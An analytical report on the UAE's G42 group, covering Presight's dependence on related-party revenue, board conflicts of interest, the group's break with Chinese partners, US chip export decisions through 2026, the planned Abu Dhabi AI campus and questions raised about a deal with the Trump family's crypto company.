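G42 Holding is private, so the best information about its customers comes from Presight, the analytics subsidiary it listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in March 2023. Presight offered 24.24% of its shares and raised about $496 million (Presight, 2023). Bayanat had raised $171 million in its own share offering five months earlier, according to TRENDS MENA (2023).

Before the sale, Bloomberg's *Mideast Spymaster Sheikh Tahnoon's AI Stocks Rely on Related-Party Sales* (2023) reported from Presight's prospectus that 99.8% of the company's 2021 revenue had come from related parties. In accounting, these are people or organisations close enough to a company to influence its dealings. Presight's include G42's other companies, the government of Abu Dhabi and the businesses that government owns. Later accounts make it possible to track this share up to 2026. The table converts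 dirhams at the fixed rate of about 3.67 to the dollar.

| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from related parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $363 million | $363 million | 99.8% |
| 2022 | $423 million | $348 million | 82% |
| 2024 | $603 million | $507 million | 84% |
| 2025 | $825 million | $636 million | 77% |
| First half of 2026 | $382 million | $179 million | 47% |

These percentages only approximate the government's share, because they include sales to sister companies and leave out foreign governments with no tie to Abu Dhabi. The exact share can't be calculated because Presight uses an exemption in international accounting rules that lets state-linked companies avoid itemising their dealings with the state. But Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* states that the group "mainly deals with government entities as customers".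 Presight's early work fits that description, as it supplied pandemic management tools to the UAE and video analytics to Expo 2020, the world fair in Dubai.

Much of Presight's foreign revenue in 2025 came from related parties, so it is weak evidence that the company can win business without its connections. Foreign sales more than doubled that year, to 1,168 million dirhams, and included work such as a smart city project in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. But related parties paid Presight 2,336 million dirhams, while all its sales inside the UAE came to only 1,862 million, so at least 474 million dirhams of the foreign revenue, or about two-fifths, must have come from related parties. Abu Dhabi bodies may be paying for projects abroad, or G42's other companies may hold the contracts and pass on the work.

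Presight's *Review Report and Condensed Consolidated Interim Financial Information* shows the fall to 47% in 2026, the first strong sign of a broader customer base. The figure covers only six unaudited months, and a few large contracts could reverse the fall.

Presight also grew through a transfer within the group. It took over AIQ in June 2024, and AIQ contributed 460 million dirhams to its revenue that year. Presight's total revenue rose by 432 million dirhams, so it would have fallen slightly without AIQ.

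Deloitte approved Presight's 2023 accounts but identified revenue as the area that most needed checking. According to Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2023* (2024), the company had booked revenue on contracts that customers had awarded but not yet finalised. Auditors routinely flag such matters, and doing so is not an accusation. Still, booking revenue this early suggests unusual confidence between Presight and its customers, since most companies wait for a finished contract.

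### The same people on both sides

International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate that Tahnoon chairs, was the cornerstone investor in Presight's initial public offering, according to The National's *Presight AI IPO* (2023). A cornerstone investor commits to buy shares before the general sale, which reassures other investors. By September 2023, IHC held 15.52% of Presight. Tahnoon also chaired the seller, G42, and Fortune (2024) describes both IHC and G42 as part of an empire he controls.

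Other investors did want the shares. The National (2023) reported nearly $26 billion of orders, although investors in a popular sale often ask for far more than they expect to get. G42 (2025) announced that in September 2025 it sold a further 2% to institutions at 3.12 dirhams a share, more than twice the flotation price of 1.34. That price is better evidence of value than the Khazna sale, because many buyers took part and the shares trade daily.

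AIQ shows how complicated these relationships can become. In 2024 ADNOC gave up 11% of AIQ and received 4% of Presight from G42. Morgan Lewis' *Presight AI Holding plc Partners with ADNOC and G42* (2024), a press release from Presight's lawyers, puts AIQ's value in this exchange at more than $1.4 billion. Presight ended up with 51% of AIQ, and its accounts record a cash price of 1,285 million dirhams, or $350 million. That price implies a value of about $686 million for all of AIQ, around half the press release's figure for the same transaction.

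G42 may have had innocent reasons, such as giving ADNOC a generous price or helping Presight's shareholders by letting them buy cheaply. Either way, the price depended on who the parties were. ADNOC now owns part of AIQ and is also its customer, with a three-year contract worth $340 million. Sultan Al Jaber runs ADNOC and chairs Presight.

The board of G42 itself has a similar mixture. At the end of 2025 its members, as listed by the Abu Dhabi Media Office, were:

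- Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman
- Peng Xiao, the chief executive
- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala
- Jassem Al Zaabi, chairman of the Abu Dhabi Department of Finance
- Egon Durban of Silver Lake
- Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft
- Martin Edelman, an American lawyer

Al Mubarak runs the fund that supplied some of G42's most important companies, and Al Zaabi heads the finance department of a government that buys from the group. Silver Lake and Microsoft offer some check on this, because they want a return on their money and have reputations to protect. Zawya's *Building scale and value through AI innovation* (2025) lists the outside shareholders as Mubadala, Silver Lake, Microsoft and the Dalio Family Office, which manages the wealth of the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio. The sizes of their stakes are not public.

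### The case for one large group, and against it

CSIS calls G42 a national champion, a company that a state helps to lead an industry by giving it assets, contracts and diplomatic support. The UAE has a plausible reason to want one in AI. Data centres and advanced chips cost billions before they earn anything, and a country of about 10 million people can't support many companies spending on that scale. A single group can buy computing power in bulk and keep it in use with work from its own health, energy and analytics companies. Foreign firms can also negotiate with one partner. Khazna, for example, is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

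Khazna's expansion is the strongest evidence for this view, though it can't show what separate companies would have built. Demand for data centres grew quickly worldwide in the same years, and Etisalat had the money and sites to expand on its own.

This consolidation has made much of the country dependent on one group. The UAE's central bank has a joint venture with Presight to modernise the country's financial infrastructure, and in 2026 it chose Core42 to build a cloud for the financial sector. A serious failure or security breach at G42 could therefore affect banks, clinics and government offices at the same time. G42 also handles medical records, maps and cybersecurity, which makes the old question of who can see its data more pressing.

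Core42 has a serious domestic rival in cloud services, as Etisalat signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon in October 2024. There is less competition in wholesale data centres, where S&P Global (2025) counts only one other specialist in the UAE, Gulf Data Hub. With so few competitors and so many customers connected to the owners, there are few independent prices for judging whether the government is getting good value.

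The argument for scale is convincing for data centres and chips, but much less so for clinics and for mapping and cybersecurity companies, which could rent computing power from G42 without belonging to it.

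## From Chinese partners to American chips: the bid to be the national AI company, 2023 to 2026

Khazna gave G42 buildings and power, but the chips had to come from abroad. Large AI systems run on thousands of specialised chips, and the best are American designs, above all Nvidia's. G42 needed US permission to bring them into the UAE. It was a poor candidate for that permission in 2023 because it used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies.

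Using several chip suppliers didn't free G42 from US export controls. It became the largest customer of Cerebras and arranged to buy chips from Qualcomm, but both companies are American and the controls cover their products too. China was the other possible source. An Emirati official told CSIS researchers that Chinese technology was inferior, but that the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere.

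### Pressure from Washington

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pushed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the newspaper that the group was trying to work with Microsoft to replace its Chinese hardware and that it complied fully with regulations. Two days later, Gordon reports, Peng Xiao said that G42 kept its partners' data safe but lost control of data or models once they reached its customers. This is close to Washington's main worry about chips, which is that a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet without having to smuggle them out.

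In December Peng told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." He said G42 could not do much more with its Chinese partners if it wanted closer relations with American ones.

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He asked her department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, which already included several BGI units. The 13 included five with DarkMatter in their names, as well as Presight, the vaccine venture Hayat Biotech and YeeCall, the Beijing company whose technology ToTok had used.

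Gallagher's central claim was that Peng ran or was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses. He cited documents his committee had reviewed, but the letter does not reproduce them. He also treated DarkMatter as a corporate affiliate of G42, a connection G42 had always denied.

G42 rejected the allegations on 11 January and called worldwide partnerships "standard practice among global technology companies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. A month later, Gallagher welcomed the news that G42 had sold its Chinese stakes.

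### How complete was the break with China?

A senior G42 representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the group had "willingly" sold passive stakes in three Chinese companies: TikTok's owner ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. In February 2024 G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, said it had sold all its investments in China. But in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had moved to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also oversees.

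Whether this counts as a break depends on what Washington feared. Moving the shares elsewhere helps if the concern was that G42 would favour companies it partly owned, but it changes very little if the concern was Tahnoon's own interests.

CSIS also points out that a Lunate fund tracking Chinese shares has 27.7% of its holdings in Alibaba. That is much weaker evidence, since an index fund buys whatever its index contains.

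The removal of Chinese hardware is better evidence of a real break. G42 said it had scrapped equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although a representative admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and seen workers stripping out Huawei equipment. Microsoft had invested in G42 and wanted export licences, so it wasn't neutral. But US officials could ask to inspect the sites, and a false account would have put those licences at risk.

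The CSIS researchers found it peculiar that China had not complained publicly, and wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding. China may also have had too much other business in the UAE to want a dispute. Non-oil trade between the two countries came to $82 billion in 2023.

G42's break with China did not extend to the rest of the country. The telecoms company e&, which then owned 40% of Khazna, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that included its data centres. Emirati and Chinese air force units trained together in Xinjiang that July. One top official told CSIS that the UAE had to decouple from China "in that isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology.

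Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale* cites an October 2025 Financial Times article for the more serious allegation that US intelligence officials caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. The article's headline refers to "UAE technology", not American technology. The senators published no intelligence to support the claim, so outsiders can't check it, just as they couldn't check the one about ToTok.

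### What the CSIS delegation saw

Much of the detail about the break comes from one trip that a group of American technology and security scholars made to the UAE in October 2024. Four of them wrote the CSIS report. They interviewed senior Emirati officials and executives of G42 and Microsoft, most of whom the report does not name, and talked to US and allied officials. They also toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft.

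The UAE embassy in Washington suggested some of the meetings, which the delegation could refuse, and the UAE government paid travel and accommodation costs for some members. CSIS paid for the research and writing, and the UAE government had no control over the text. The larger weakness is that most of the first-hand evidence came from people with an interest in the chip sales.

The report was nevertheless critical of G42 in places. It judged the Emirati commitment to AI genuine but doubted that moving shares to Lunate was a true divestment. Security at the data centre seemed to match normal commercial practice, but G42's claims could not be fully verified, and the report questioned whether commercial practice would stop a determined state. It advised Washington to support Microsoft-led projects and to be wary of endorsing G42's wider plans.

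Their hosts also complained that US export rules put the UAE in the same group as Yemen and Pakistan. One official objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors", and he and others wanted to know exactly what the country had to do to move to a less restricted group.

### Microsoft's money and a new investment fund

By then G42 had gained a great deal from choosing the American side. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the group and took a seat on its board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the companies planned to sell cloud services to governments in Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. G42 executives told CSIS that they had wanted only a partnership, not capital. Microsoft offered the money after its leaders saw G42's plan for a large geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya.

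According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Biden administration "begrudgingly" allowed Microsoft to sell advanced AI technology to the UAE, on condition that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. The first licensed chips reportedly went to a site Microsoft operated. G42 and Khazna were building three more data centres for Microsoft, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts and room for 80,000 to 90,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At this stage G42 was mainly Microsoft's builder and partner, and most of the computing power was for Microsoft's cloud.

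In March 2024 G42, Mubadala and Abu Dhabi's AI council also set up MGX, the investment fund that Tahnoon heads. Its founders expected it to reach $100 billion in assets. MGX joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a fund for data centres, and in January 2025 became one of the first four equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. These investments give Abu Dhabi a share in American AI that does not depend on the success of the emirate's own data centres.

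### From a licence to licence-free chips

The Biden administration's last major chip rule would have capped the number of advanced chips the UAE could buy. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. President Trump then visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a preliminary deal on chips and a giant AI campus.

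| Date | US decision | Chips | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Licence for a site Microsoft operates | Nvidia H100s | Security rules and G42's break with Chinese technology |
| May 2025 | Preliminary agreement with the UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Matching Emirati investment in US data centres |
| November 2025 | Licence for G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | An approved security and compliance system |
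| July 2026 | Licence-free purchases by G42 and Core42 | No set number | Expires on 6 April 2027 |

The November licence was a cautious start, covering only about a third of G42's planned annual share. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi AI company. G42 placed its chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls that follows Commerce Department guidance.

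American officials also wanted to see how G42's customers used the chips. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let US policymakers check whether anyone was using its computers in breach of export rules. After a meeting with the UAE in March, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

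The larger change came on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The UAE leaves the export groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. It joins a favoured group that includes South Korea, India and European states.
2. On its own, that move would have ended the licence requirement for most AI chips going to the UAE. The department therefore keeps the requirement for the UAE specifically.
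3. It then exempts UAE government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42.

MGX is not on the list, but the department intends to review licence applications involving it "favorably".

G42's exemption lasts until 6 April 2027. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule doesn't define a US company. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was a new company based in the United States. G42 declined to comment. It would be strange for Abu Dhabi to keep its access to chips by giving up control of the national champion it had built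 to use them.

### What the United States got in return

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investment with investment in American data centres. According to the Wall Street Journal, Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

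*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that Washington gave away too much. Winter-Levy was also one of the CSIS report's four authors. The US government had attached its limits on Chinese remote access to the export licences, so those limits lapsed when G42 no longer needed a licence. As the rules stood in August 2026, the three writers saw no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia.

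Al Kaissi, by then chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the change "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 promised in its own statement to maintain "rigorous safeguards".

G42 has a strong reason to keep that promise until April 2027, because it may need the Commerce Secretary's approval again. But a promise is weaker than a licence condition, which the US government can enforce directly. The critics are right about what Washington gave up, although the expiry date gives it back some leverage.

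### The five-gigawatt campus

The chips are for the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building with American technology companies. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, about 31 times that of the three data centres for Microsoft. One gigawatt of this is Stargate UAE, a cluster for OpenAI. In January 2026 Peng said that the first chip deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. In September TNW still described the campus as under construction and did not report that the first 200 megawatts were online.

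A published delivery plan covers 4% of the campus, and the rest depends on money, chips and power. Peng has quoted a price of $45 billion for each gigawatt of data centres and their energy supply, at which the full campus would cost $225 billion.

Power could also be tight. The consultancy PwC forecast in 2024 that the UAE would have 26.6 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2030 and need 21.2 for domestic use. A five-gigawatt campus running at full load would use almost all the remaining capacity. PwC's figures leave out a possible second nuclear plant, which could add about five gigawatts, but Emirati officials expected the plant to take seven to ten years to build.

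The war adds a physical danger, since Iran has threatened the Stargate site. Leber and colleagues expect companies to be slow to invest in the region while the fighting continues. They also note that G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies.

### The Trump family's crypto company

Critics of the chip decisions also point to a private deal. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Tahnoon reportedly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for about $500 million. Senate Banking Democrats report that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front. Peng and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that its stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value, would be used for MGX's $2 billion investment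 in the crypto exchange Binance.

The senators list ten later policy decisions that helped the UAE, including the chip deals, and suggest a possible "pay to play" scheme. After the July 2026 rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

Helberg rejected the accusation. He told Congress that the accusation's premise, that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, was false because the United States wants to export AI chips. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties to China. No investigation has found improper conduct.

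The payments create an obvious conflict of interest, but they don't show that anyone changed a policy because of them. The administration scrapped the Biden chip rule for every country, and Humain received the same licence as G42, which fits Helberg's account. His account has a harder time explaining the July 2026 rule, which favoured the UAE alone, though the war with Iran is another plausible reason for it.

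### What Peng and Tahnoon want to build

Peng compares AI to electricity. At a Dubai technology fair in October 2024, he proposed an "intelligence grid" of data centres and networks that would supply AI as a utility. He estimated that the world had less than 60 gigawatts of data centres and would need 300 to 500. At $45 billion a gigawatt, building the difference would cost roughly $11 trillion to $20 trillion. Selling AI as a utility suits a country with spare power, since a data centre turns electricity into a service that customers abroad can buy over a cable. Peng has an interest in a large forecast because his company sells data centres.

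Tahnoon has said much less in public. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, he chaired a G42 board meeting in November 2025 at which the board set out plans to expand the Intelligence Grid and to put AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, into health care, finance, government and industry. The office's statement attributes the plans to the board and doesn't quote him.

A foreign government official described a bolder view to two CSIS researchers, saying Tahnoon believes that AI will soon be able to do any job a human can, and that this will revolutionize both the economy and national security. Such a belief would help explain the scale of the spending, but Tahnoon had not stated it publicly, and the official remains anonymous.

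### Safety commitments

G42 has published a safety framework for frontier AI, the most capable models, and its board promised in November 2025 to expand the company's safety frameworks as it deploys agents. The Microsoft deal contains the commitments that another company can enforce. According to Semafor reporting cited by CSIS, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. Given ToTok, the surveillance ban is the most important of these terms. It is unclear whether the ban covers the chips that G42 now buys for itself.

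G42 also told CSIS that it had adopted more than 100 security and privacy controls from a US government standard, and that it checked customers closely, especially those training frontier models. Many of these measures are normal for large data centres. One executive complained that compliance had made G42's costs too high and was driving customers to less strict competitors. The complaint makes it more believable that the controls were real, but the added costs also give G42 a reason to loosen them when it can.

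### The other Emirati model builder

G42 and the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi are both contenders to lead Emirati AI. The institute builds the Falcon family of models, while G42 has Jais. In 2024 the institute claimed that Falcon 2 beat Llama 3, from the American company Meta. Emirati technology and business professionals told CSIS that year that the country's models performed poorly next to American ones, which they used at work.

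Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president who heads the state's Advanced Technology Research Council, wants the UAE to use American technology through G42 and Microsoft while also building AI platforms that "we control, we own". Under this plan, G42 leads in data centres and chips but shares the work on models. G42 also relies on models from elsewhere. In July 2026 it joined an Nvidia-founded alliance that promotes open models, which anyone can download and run, and Peng called such models "essential", according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*.
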